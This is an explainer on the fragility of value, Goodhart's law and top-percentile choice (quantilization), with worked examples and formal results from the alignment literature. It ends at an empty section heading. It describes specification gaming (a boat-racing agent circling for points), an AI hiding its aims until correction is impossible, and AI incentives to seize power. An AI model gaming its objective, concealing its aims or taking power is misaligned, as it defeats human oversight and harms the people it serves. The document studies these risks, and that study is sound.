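# The fragility of value and the safety of choosing from the top percentile of a proxy

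## What are proxies, maximisers and top-percentile choosers?

The fragility of value is the thesis that if a powerful agent pursues goals that match human values nearly but not exactly, the resulting future will hold almost nothing that people care about. The thesis developed in writing on artificial intelligence, because designers cannot write down everything they want and have to give a system a simpler goal. One suggested safeguard is to have the system pick at random among the options that score in the top few percent on this simpler goal, rather than take the one with the best score. Critics reply that the top few percent of possible options may still be worthless. Much of the disagreement depends on how one specifies a few terms from decision theory and statistics that both sides use.

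### Outcomes, true value and proxies

The *outcome space* is the set of all possible outcomes. Its size depends on how finely one describes the world. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four outcomes. If one describes the Earth atom by atom, every possible arrangement of the atoms is a separate outcome. *True value* is how good an outcome is by the values of the people the system should serve. Nobody can write true value down as a formula, so a system optimises a *proxy*, an imperfect measure that rises and falls with true value most of the time. Exam marks, for instance, are a proxy for learning. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a goal G and a proxy M, each of which assigns a number to every state of the world. The decision-maker knows too little to act on G and so acts on M.

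A *maximiser* is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected proxy score. An option's expected score is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Theorists have long used maximisers as the idealised model of a rational agent. But a maximiser gives no weight to anything its proxy leaves out. For example, a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, whose proxy doesn't include the health of the market, has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

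*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several small versions of this that have already happened. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without ever finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under selection for walking speed grew long legs and fell over, which counted as moving fast. In both cases the search worked, but the designers had scored the wrong thing.

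### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is the wording that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from. Manheim and Garrabrant split the law into four forms. Some of the examples below are theirs, and others come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

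- Regressional: a high score is partly merit and partly luck in the measurement, so whoever selects high scorers selects luck too. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height suggested.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but the proxy does not produce the goal, so pushing on it achieves nothing. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
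- Extremal: hard selection reaches cases quite unlike the ones in which people saw the proxy work. A wind gauge past its design limit may read too low, and then the usual link between the reading and the damage breaks.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. The standard story, possibly a legend, has British officials in India paying for dead cobras and the locals breeding cobras to collect.

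These forms differ a lot in how much harm they do. In the simplest version of the regressional form, the score equals merit plus bell-curve noise. If the noise varies as much as merit does, a candidate who scores ten points above average is on average only five points better than average. The high scorers are less good than their scores suggest, but they are still the right people to pick. The extremal form can be much worse, since past some point a higher score may go with a lower true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Demski and Garrabrant add that the four forms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order listed. Testing a proxy with a weak optimiser may therefore give no sign of the problems a stronger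 one would run into.

### Choosing from the top percentile

Top-percentile choice is mainly an answer to the extremal form. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked it out for a 2016 workshop and named the resulting agent a *quantilizer*. Unlike a maximiser, a quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives each option a probability before any selection by score. In the example from *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, the options are actions, and each one's probability is the probability that a human would perform it. A quantilizer with that base distribution is a compromise between a human and a maximiser, because it selects for high proxy scores but still favours actions that people are likely to take.

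A top-percentile chooser ranks the options by proxy score and, starting from the top, adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches some fraction q. It discards the rest and draws at random from the options that remain, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, this is a random draw from the top one percent. An option a with base probability B(a) is chosen with probability B(a)/q if it lies above the cut and zero if it lies below. (An option that straddles the cut gets the remaining probability.) Carey points out that the chooser imitates the base distribution at q = 1 and, as q shrinks towards zero, becomes a maximiser over the options that have nonzero base probability.

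The percentage counts probability, not the number of options. If humans would almost never do something, it takes up almost none of the top one percent, however many variants of it exist and however well they score. Because probabilities are divided by q, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Taylor used this to derive a limit on the expected harm, which is at most ten times that of the base distribution for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01.

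Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. Somebody who picks at random will very likely be fine, even without knowing which apple is rotten. But if they search as hard as possible for the apple that looks best by a faulty test, they might end up choosing from only bad ones.

### One thousand plans

Suppose that a system has 1,000 plans to choose from, all equally likely under the base distribution. One plan games the proxy, with the highest proxy score but a true value of −100. Among the rest, plans with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true values. The other 9 plans in the top 1% by proxy score have an average true value of 9. The other 99 plans in the top 10%, which include those 9, have an average true value of 8.

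A maximiser picks the gaming plan and gets −100. A top-1% chooser draws from the top ten plans, so it averages (−100 + 9 × 9)/10 = −1.9. A top-10% chooser draws from the top hundred, so it averages (−100 + 99 × 8)/100 = 6.92.

| Chooser | Chance of the gaming plan | Average true value | KL divergence from the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1 in 100 | 6.92 | 3.32 bits |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10 | −1.9 | 6.64 bits |
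| Maximiser | certain | −100 | 9.97 bits |

The top-1% chooser does very well nine times out of ten, but it does worse than the top-10% chooser overall because it picks the gaming plan the remaining time. Without that plan, the top-1% chooser would average 9 and the top-10% chooser 8. The top-1% chooser would still do better if the gaming plan were only slightly bad. The two break even when the plan is worth −2, and below that the top-10% chooser does better.

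The numbers are invented, and they do not show that 10% is the right fraction. If fifty gaming plans were at the top of the list instead of one, choosing from the top 10% would be a disaster too. The right q depends on how many such plans there are and how bad they get, and a designer with an imperfect proxy does not know either of these.

The last column of the table gives the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each option, divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm. Then average those logarithms, weighting each option by its new probability:

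$$D(P \,\|\, B) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{B(x)}$$

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. The top-1% chooser raises the probability of each of the ten surviving plans from 1/1,000 to 1/10. This is a factor of 100, so the answer is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. In general, choosing uniformly from the top fraction q gives log₂(1/q) bits, so each halving of q adds one bit.

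KL divergence is an average, though, so it can stay small even when one option becomes much more likely. For example, a chooser that takes the gaming plan half the time and otherwise draws evenly from the remaining 999 plans is only about 4 bits from the base distribution. That is closer than the top-1% chooser, yet it picks the gaming plan five times as often. Limiting KL divergence is therefore different from limiting how much likelier any one option can become, although a quantilizer respects both limits.

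### Smallness and sensitivity

People who call value "fragile" often have two claims in mind at once, neither of which implies the other. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which gave the thesis its name, contains both. The first claim, *smallness*, is that good outcomes are a tiny share of the outcome space. The second is that hard optimisation for slightly wrong values yields a future with almost none of the true value. This sensitivity to error is *fragility of value* in the strict sense. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, as do most recent formal treatments.

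Smallness can hold without sensitivity. Suppose one outcome in a billion is good and the rest are worthless, and the proxy is off by at most one point on a 100-point scale for every outcome. A maximiser's pick is then at most two points worse than the best outcome, because its proxy score is at least as high as the best outcome's and each score is off by at most one point. But consider a quantilizer that draws from the top 1%, with a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Even with a perfect proxy, it would almost always pick a worthless outcome, because the top 1% contains ten million outcomes for every good one.

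The railway junction example shows that a small error in an agent's values can lead to a terrible outcome even when good outcomes are common. Cross and colleagues describe two trains approaching a junction, with an agent in charge of both switches. The best outcome, worth 0.9, is that both trains go straight. If only one turns, there is a delay, and the outcome is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train it is. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0. Three of the four outcomes are therefore tolerable. The agent values those three as humans do but gives the crash a 1.0, so as a maximiser it crashes the trains. The thousand plans have the same structure, with an even smaller share of errors.

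In these cases, "slightly wrong" can mean either a small error everywhere or a huge error in one place. A proxy with the first kind of error is safe to maximise, but one with the second may not be. The direction of the error also matters. A maximiser is unaffected if the proxy rates one mediocre plan too low, but it does damage if the proxy rates a terrible plan highest.

The two claims are connected, because smallness in one sense makes sensitivity worse. Cross and colleagues ask how many outcomes a proxy must get wrong before it could lead a maximiser to the worst one. If no outcome is perfect by human values, one error is enough. If ten outcomes are perfect (and the human values have at least three distinct levels), it takes eleven, since the proxy has to mark down all ten and then rate a terrible outcome above them. The fewer outcomes people would be entirely happy with, the fewer errors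 it takes.

The distinction between sensitivity and smallness matters for choosing between the two kinds of agent, however, because sensitivity is a problem for maximisers and smallness is a problem for top-percentile choosers, at least when the percentage is taken over the whole outcome space. So someone can accept every example of a proxy gone wrong and still think that quantilizers don't help.

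In the junction example, suppose that the agent draws from the top half of outcomes as ranked by its faulty values, and that all four outcomes are equally likely in the base distribution. It crashes the trains half the time and averages 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.5 average from setting the switches by coin toss. Now suppose that only the base distribution changes, so that it copies human signallers, who turn both trains by mistake once in a million times. With the same faulty values, the agent now causes a crash twice in a million times.

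Demski and Garrabrant ask where such "trusted" distributions would come from. A base distribution over all arrangements of matter contains hardly anything good to select. A distribution over ordinary human actions contains mostly harmless ones, but perhaps few that would accomplish what people want a powerful system for. So the case for top-percentile choice depends on which distribution the percentage is taken over, which the method's name does not specify, and on whether that distribution makes the method safe, useful, both or neither.

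## Why might a small error in values ruin the future?

A safeguard against maximisers is worth having only if maximising nearly the right thing is dangerous. It was dangerous in the railway junction example, but Cross and colleagues designed that example so that it could end in a crash. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued much more broadly in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values reliably and in detail.

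### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote that his claim relies on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he did not go through them all again. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Valuable things come about because some agent values them and acts to create them.
2. Most possible minds do not share human values, and greater intelligence would not give them those values.
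3. Human value has several parts, and for some of them, losing that part alone would make the future worthless.
4. A sufficiently powerful agent will shape the whole future by its own values, and nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.
5. Therefore, a powerful agent that lacks even one of the essential parts will produce a future with almost no value.

Yudkowsky defends step 1 against people who would rather let the future go its own way. They picture a galaxy of strange beings with their own goals and think it narrow-minded to insist on human ones. He says he would welcome such a galaxy, but that it is what the future looks like if things go right. The wish for variety and strangeness is itself a human value, and it affects the future only if something that holds it has some power. He contrasts this galaxy with what a paperclip maximiser would produce. This imagined agent cares only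 about the number of paperclips and would turn everything it could reach into them.

An agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. If a paperclip maximiser came to care about friendship, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason not to change. This is a reason to doubt the common objection to step 2 that a superintelligence would surely notice that its goal was pointless and replace it.

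For step 3, Yudkowsky gives three cases. One mind has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. The third case is an agent that has the rest of human value but gives no weight to subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky concludes that there is more than one possible "single blow" that would destroy all value, although not every one would.

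He barely argues for step 4 in the essay and instead assumes it in his cases. For example, the mind without boredom keeps repeating its experience as far as it can reach, and nobody stops it.

### How much the cases prove

Yudkowsky gives reasons for his claims about how minds work, but his claim that one omission makes the future worthless depends almost entirely on how readers react to the cases. He offers no argument that an endlessly repeated perfect experience is worth next to nothing, and expects people to see it. He also admits that he doesn't quite know whether an agent without subjective experience is possible.

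Not everyone reacts as he does. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that a decent number of people, including friends of his, endorse a future of repeated bliss or of wonderful experiences without contact with reality. Somebody who thinks that repeated bliss is worth half as much as a varied life can agree that losing boredom would be terrible and still think that half the value would remain.

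The disagreement is partly about how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts and a future scores between 0 and 1 on each. A future that scores 0 on one part and 1 on all the others keeps nine tenths of the possible value if the scores add up, but none if they multiply. Yudkowsky's verdicts make sense if the scores for boredom, contact with reality and consciousness multiply. This is quite plausible for consciousness, because it is hard to say what the other parts would be worth if nobody experienced anything, but it is much less clear for boredom.

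Even if all three verdicts are correct, they only show that some omissions are fatal. To conclude that a designer who makes a small mistake will probably lose everything, one must also show that the likely mistakes are of this kind. Carlsmith repeats Katja Grace's observation that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Each case leaves out a whole component of human value.

Yudkowsky has also made the more general claim, quoted by Carlsmith, that if one takes an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and starts to mutate it, the value of what the AI creates falls off rapidly. But this measures the size of the error in bytes, and changing one byte of a program can reverse what it does. An AI that has learned its values from examples might instead misjudge one situation in a thousand, and we can't infer the consequences of that error from an argument about mutated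 bytes.

### Does every small difference matter?

The closest Carlsmith has found to a general argument is an extension of extremal Goodhart. Suppose an agent's values are slightly wrong but correlate with the true values in familiar situations. A very powerful agent searches a much larger space of outcomes, most of which are unlike any familiar situation. If the two sets of values are no longer correlated there, we should expect the outcome the agent ranks highest to be about as good as one picked at random, which is worth almost nothing if good outcomes are extremely rare.

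Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. The correlation need not break down if the error is small for every outcome. In 2025 he still had not seen anyone work out the theory rigorously.

His own definition of value fragility does not mention humans or machines. It holds if, whenever two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them has optimised very intensely will by default be worth little to the other. He keeps this apart from several claims that people tend to run together with it:

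- *Reflection leads people apart.* Agents with slightly different psychologies might reach different values if they thought things through, or they might all end up in the same place. Value fragility is silent on this. Even if reflection removed most differences, the remaining ones could be disastrous.
- *Real agents will optimise that intensely.* This is a prediction about future AI systems and the people who use them, and value fragility could be true without it.
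- *Many agents would be no better than one.* If a hundred AIs with slightly wrong values divided up the universe, the result might be paperclips in one place and staples and thumbtacks in others. Many people feel that a balance of power would help, but Carlsmith has not found a convincing explanation of why it should.

Of these, the prediction about real agents matters most to anyone who hopes to limit optimisation. Carlsmith thinks it may be a mistake to assume, as people usually do, that a superintelligence will optimise intensely for whatever it wants, and that the paperclip maximiser encourages this assumption. That imagined agent has a single goal, can always use more resources, has no time limit and cares only about outcomes. An AI that got 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources would have much less to gain from taking the rest. If a method such as quantilization let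 people use a superintelligence without it optimising so hard, value fragility could be true without mattering very much.

Even mild optimisation for paperclips would produce very little love or music, but paperclips are a long way from human values, so they are a poor example of a *small* error. Carlsmith instead considers an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In ordinary situations it would behave much like an AI with the correct concepts, and it's far less obvious how much optimisation it would take for the two to behave differently.

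### Are other people's values close enough?

Nothing in the extremal Goodhart argument restricts it to machines. Humans' values differ too, and Carlsmith asks what would stop the argument from applying to humans.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules agree that people should give to charity and should not steal from the poor. But if they follow their theories to the extreme, utilitarians should fill the universe with drugged rats, and religious believers should spend all their time singing hymns in giant jewelled cubes. Carlsmith adds a case with even closer starting points. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about suffering. The two groups read the same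 blogs and think in similar ways, but the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss and the negative utilitarians' may be empty.

People often answer that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many people's values are also partly selfish, and two perfect egoists with identical psychologies would still disagree about who should have everything.

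Taken without limit, the argument implies that one can trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even oneself after reading a book that changes one's mind. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky does too. He thinks that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If so, either the argument as stated is flawed or humans have something in common that keeps their values from diverging too far. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith mentions the answer that AIs differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another. This is reasonable, but it implies that value can survive some differences, and the thought experiments do not help to determine how large those differences can be.

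Carlsmith also names two fairly clear exceptions. An agent that gives at least a little weight to other agents' values will leave something for them. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may have little to fear from a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. The first exception may be less comforting than it seems, because under intense optimisation the agent's kindness might also have to be exactly the right kind.

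If an AI's ideal future is worthless to humans, then humans' ideal future is probably worthless to the AI too. This would give it a reason to seize power even if the attempt might fail. Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce that incentive by making credible commitments to share power, so that the AI would find a future under human control acceptable.

### Would any capable mind get bored?

One objection to Yudkowsky's main example is that boredom is useful. Any agent that learns has to divide its time between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it knows. Humans may have evolved boredom to manage this tradeoff, and if so, other successful minds should have it too.

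Yudkowsky replies to this in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). A paperclip maximiser would explore, but only as long as it expected to find something better. At first, it would put a lot of resources into looking for more efficient ways to harvest material and make paperclips. It would always use the best method it had found so far. As improvements became rarer, it would spend less time thinking and more time producing.

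For example, suppose the agent has a million hours of production ahead. An hour of research is worthwhile if it speeds up production by more than one part in a million. Once no research is likely to do that, the agent will use the same method for all the remaining time and lose nothing by doing so.

People are different because they want novelty for its own sake, even though evolution may have produced boredom as a way to make them explore. Yudkowsky compares this to sex, which people enjoy even when they use birth control.

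Human boredom is also selective in ways that another mind might not copy. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. But people are supposed to get bored with playing the same level of a video game forever, even if the pixels change colour slightly each time. Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom the new colour *would* be enough to prevent boredom. Their civilisation would seem hopelessly repetitive to humans, even though they had a kind of boredom. So an agent's values could include boredom but specify it wrongly.

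Some commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that the post described Yudkowsky's idea of boredom rather than humanity's. Plenty of people are happy to bowl every week or play Mario Kart thousands of times. One commenter saw no reason people should not settle for pure pleasure once they had met their obligations to others.

Yudkowsky's reply to the evolutionary objection works well in a world where an agent eventually runs out of useful things to learn. An agent facing rivals or changing conditions might have to explore for much longer, although it would be exploring its rivals' tactics rather than new kinds of music. The commenters' objection is harder to answer. If humans disagree about how much repetition is too much, it is hard to argue that a mind with a different answer would lose everything of value.

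The essay also contains a remark that fits poorly with its thesis. Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved only these qualities, humans might want to be friends with it. Such a species would have inherited nothing from humans, so if its future would still be worth something, a few central features may matter a great deal and the remaining detail much less.

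### Can machines learn what is too complicated to write down?

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, is one of the main critics of the fragility of value thesis, which she discusses in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She compares human values to human faces. Somebody who tried to define a face in writing might easily forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has seen many photographs doesn't make this sort of mistake, and it can generate faces that look right nearly all of the time. Yudkowsky's minds without boredom or consciousness resemble the written description that leaves out the nostrils. An AI that learned about human flourishing from a huge number of examples would have an imperfect picture of it, but the picture probably wouldn't be missing an entire component.

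Defenders of the thesis reply that a face generator produces typical faces and does not look for the most face-like image possible. An agent that optimises for human flourishing instead searches for whatever scores highest on its learned measure. When researchers search for the image that an image-recognition network responds to most strongly, they often get noise and strange repeating patterns that no human would recognise.

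Supporters of the comparison answer that nobody has to use a learned model in this way. A system can combine a generator trained on realistic images with a classifier that steers it towards the desired kind, and so produce good images without maximising any single score. But this works because the images stay close to the generator's training data. Critics think the best futures would look very strange to people today, so a system that stayed close to the familiar would never find them.

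Both sides seem to be right about their own case. Face generators are good evidence that machines can learn complicated human concepts well enough to produce typical examples, but not that the highest-scoring example will be any good. So Grace's comparison supports choosing from a base distribution more than it supports the safety of a maximiser with learned values.

Grace also questions whether one AI would suddenly take over and lock in its values forever. If AI systems gained influence gradually and people could still modify them, a good outcome would depend on whether people corrected errors faster than that influence grew. She notes that the world is already full of people, companies and political processes whose aims do not match broad human values, and that laws and social pressure restrain most of them.

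The usual reply is that these checks work because no single actor is much more powerful than all the others. They might fail against an AI with that much power, even if it had gained it slowly. An AI might also hide its real aims until people could no longer correct it. This is a disagreement about how AI development will go, and somebody could take Grace's side while accepting everything Yudkowsky says about boredom.

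### Knowing human values and acting on them

Language models seem to be an even better counterexample than face generators. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in an interview with Carlsmith that GPT-4 does not seem like a paperclip maximiser, because it understands human values and can explain why turning the galaxy into paperclips would be bad. Matthew Barnett has also argued that language models already grasp what people value.

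The standard reply is that an AI could know what people value without wanting it. A con artist may understand honesty better than most honest people. A superintelligence would know about human values for the same reason it would know about chemistry, and neither would determine its goals.

Bill Hibbard once proposed that an AI should learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then try to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. Some readers take this as a prediction that machines would not learn the concept of happiness properly, at least not before designers had to give them their goals. Others say the point was always that the AI would understand happiness perfectly and not care about it. Language models are strong evidence against the prediction about learning. They are much weaker evidence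 about whether an AI would care, because a model can describe a value accurately without acting on it.

They may be some evidence, though. Carlsmith argues that it matters *when* a system acquires a concept. Evolution could not make humans care directly about passing on their genes, because early humans had no such concept. Instead, it gave them desires for things like food and sex. Language models learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so that training can build on the right concepts. This doesn't guarantee that the system will care about honesty, but it makes it more likely.

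### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith dispute now

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the case for pessimism in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Carlsmith summarises it, they argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training. Such an AI will most want a world that humans would find worthless, and a superintelligent one could take over and create it.

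The book does not rely heavily on the old thesis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains that current technology is too poor for designers to get close enough for a near miss. He no longer expects an AI that cares about love, fun and novelty but not music. He expects training to produce some values that are roughly right in familiar cases but that are maximised elsewhere by something very different from what the designers hoped for. The error that worries him now is quite large, so the argument depends less on the claim that tiny errors are fatal.

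Behind this concern, Carlsmith still sees a more general worry that an AI's motivations have to be exactly right. He accepts that if an AI with slightly wrong values optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes, the result will be roughly worthless. But he thinks no one should build such an AI, and that developers should aim for a *corrigible* one, which follows instructions and lets people correct it or shut it down even though its values are imperfect.

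He argues that this goal tolerates more error, and explains why by comparing an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the first AI is safe because it refuses to lie to gain power, the second will be safe too, as long as the two concepts agree about the options it actually faces. Two honest people may likewise disagree about far-fetched cases and still both be trustworthy.

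Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising cats and creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can be slightly wrong about what a cat is and still label nearly all photographs correctly, but the same error could make the image it scores as most cat-like look nothing like a cat. A rule against lying is more like the classifier, because the AI uses it to reject options, not to find the most honest action possible. Even if the AI did look for the action that best fit a slightly wrong idea of honesty, there is no particular reason why that action should involve taking over the world.

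This does not solve the problem of an AI that also pursues ambitious long-term goals, and Carlsmith admits that some useful AIs will have to pursue them. Such an AI has an incentive to look for whatever its rules fail to forbid. If it refuses to lie, for example, it may find a way to gain power without lying. The rules also have to be given the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI will break them when the stakes are high enough, and if they are absolute, it may become so cautious about breaking them that it is useless.

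Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. A concept that had matched honesty in every test might then stop matching it. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could raise an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it again at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on the tasks it performs in use.

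How well good behaviour carries over to new situations is partly an empirical question. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025, shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, that existing AIs had done fairly well at this. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal of its own, but he warned that this could change fast. He also says that nobody has made a case for the fragility of *corrigibility* that compares even with the incomplete case for the fragility of value. It would have to show that a small change in an AI's rules probably leads it to seek power, despite identical behaviour in training.

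He is optimistic mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could use to help with safety research. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that depending on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motivations would be extremely dangerous, and he wants developers to find an alternative before they have to rely on such AIs.

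## Can the fragility of value be proved in a model?

Yudkowsky's cases persuade only readers who react to them as he does. A mathematical model can show what must be true of a proxy, the world and human values for optimisation to ruin the outcome, although it can't settle how bad a world without boredom would be. Researchers have now proved several results about these conditions.

### Proxies that leave something out

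Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of L attributes. People want more of each one, so true value U rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, where C is a function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

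Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose that an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly to free resources, without changing the proxy, and then spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

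This does not yet prove Yudkowsky's claim about omissions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", because people might be happy to give up an attribute that barely matters.

Their example of a harmful omission is a system that ranks content for a website's users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best feasible state has 5 of each, for a true value of 20. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true value of 18. Moving towards a more even split can raise true value at first. But if no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each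 of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a true value of about 14.1. When the authors ran their version of the example, true value also rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

Their second theorem is about how bad the result can get. Its condition is that for every level of value u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u is *compact*. Here that means nobody can keep changing the world in any direction without either running out of resources or falling below u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually take true value down to any given u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this guarantee fails too.

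To see why, take the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. The robot can beat that score by taking a bit more from an attribute the proxy omits, as long as that attribute can go lower. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. This argument holds however the robot searches.

Diminishing returns are enough to make the sets compact, given some technical conditions. The value people get from each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute has to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. Each further gain in ad revenue is then worth less, while each further loss of diversity does at least as much harm as the last.

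### Does an omission always do harm?

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. He considers a world with two features, x and y, which could stand for happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and is worth about 6.64. Suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is x alone. The optimiser then ends with y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if the world started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

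Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to determine whether people end up worse off. The theorem is about what would happen if beauty could fall far enough, but here beauty can't fall below zero. If the lower bound were −10, the optimiser would reduce beauty to −10 to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the world would be worth about −5.7.

The numbers also show *when* the damage happens. The table gives the most beauty that is feasible at each level of happiness.

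| Happiness (the proxy) | Most beauty feasible | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.10 | 1.51 | 5.61 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

An optimiser that starts at (2, 2) can reach (4, 2) without giving up any beauty, which raises true value from 4 to 6. Gaining the last 6% of the proxy score then reduces true value by 29%. So even in the case where optimisation helps, it would have helped much more if it had stopped early.

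Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes any true value that has a floor. If no state can be worth less than zero, for example, then the set of states worth at least zero contains every state, and it is unbounded because the condition ignores the lower bounds on the features. But a floor doesn't stop the optimiser from heading for the corner. Neth puts x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. This preserves the ranking of states, and the optimiser ends up in the same bad place as before. Excluding such values is awkward for anyone who wants to use the theorem to support the fragility thesis, since a universe of paperclips is usually supposed to be worth nothing, not minus infinity.

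He offers two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, some omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, the first theorem implies that maximising the proxy will not lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, the theorem implies that people will eventually be worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for every starting state. Actual Balance holds only if the starting state includes some beauty and is worth more than about 4.25, so (3, 3) satisfies it and (2, 2) does not.

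These conditions also assume less about human values than Compactness does. Compactness requires assigning numbers to value, although the choice of zero and unit does not matter. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only the set of best states, so people who doubt that value comes in amounts can still use both conditions.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. It contains the judgement that every feasible world without the omitted feature is worse than today's, and the theorem adds only that an optimiser will end up in such a world. Neth defends the judgement with the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain from publishing somewhat less significant papers, but no number of worthless ones would make up for losing significance altogether. That seems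 right for research, but for boredom it is the same judgement that Yudkowsky asked his readers to make, so people who disagreed with him have no reason to grant the premise now.

"Worse than today" is also a much weaker conclusion than "almost worthless". The optimiser in Neth's example keeps 64% of the best possible value. If true value were x *times* y instead of x plus y, the best state would be worth about 11 and the optimiser would end with zero. The constraint, the proxy and the final state are the same in both versions, so the theorem doesn't determine whether leaving something out of the proxy destroys about a third of the value or all of it.

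The results are also about the long run and don't show how soon the harm comes. They concern a proxy that nobody revises, though both papers discuss what people could gain by revising it. And they apply only to proxies that leave out something people care about, not to those that mention everything but get some of it wrong.

### Can a ruinous agent pass a strict test?

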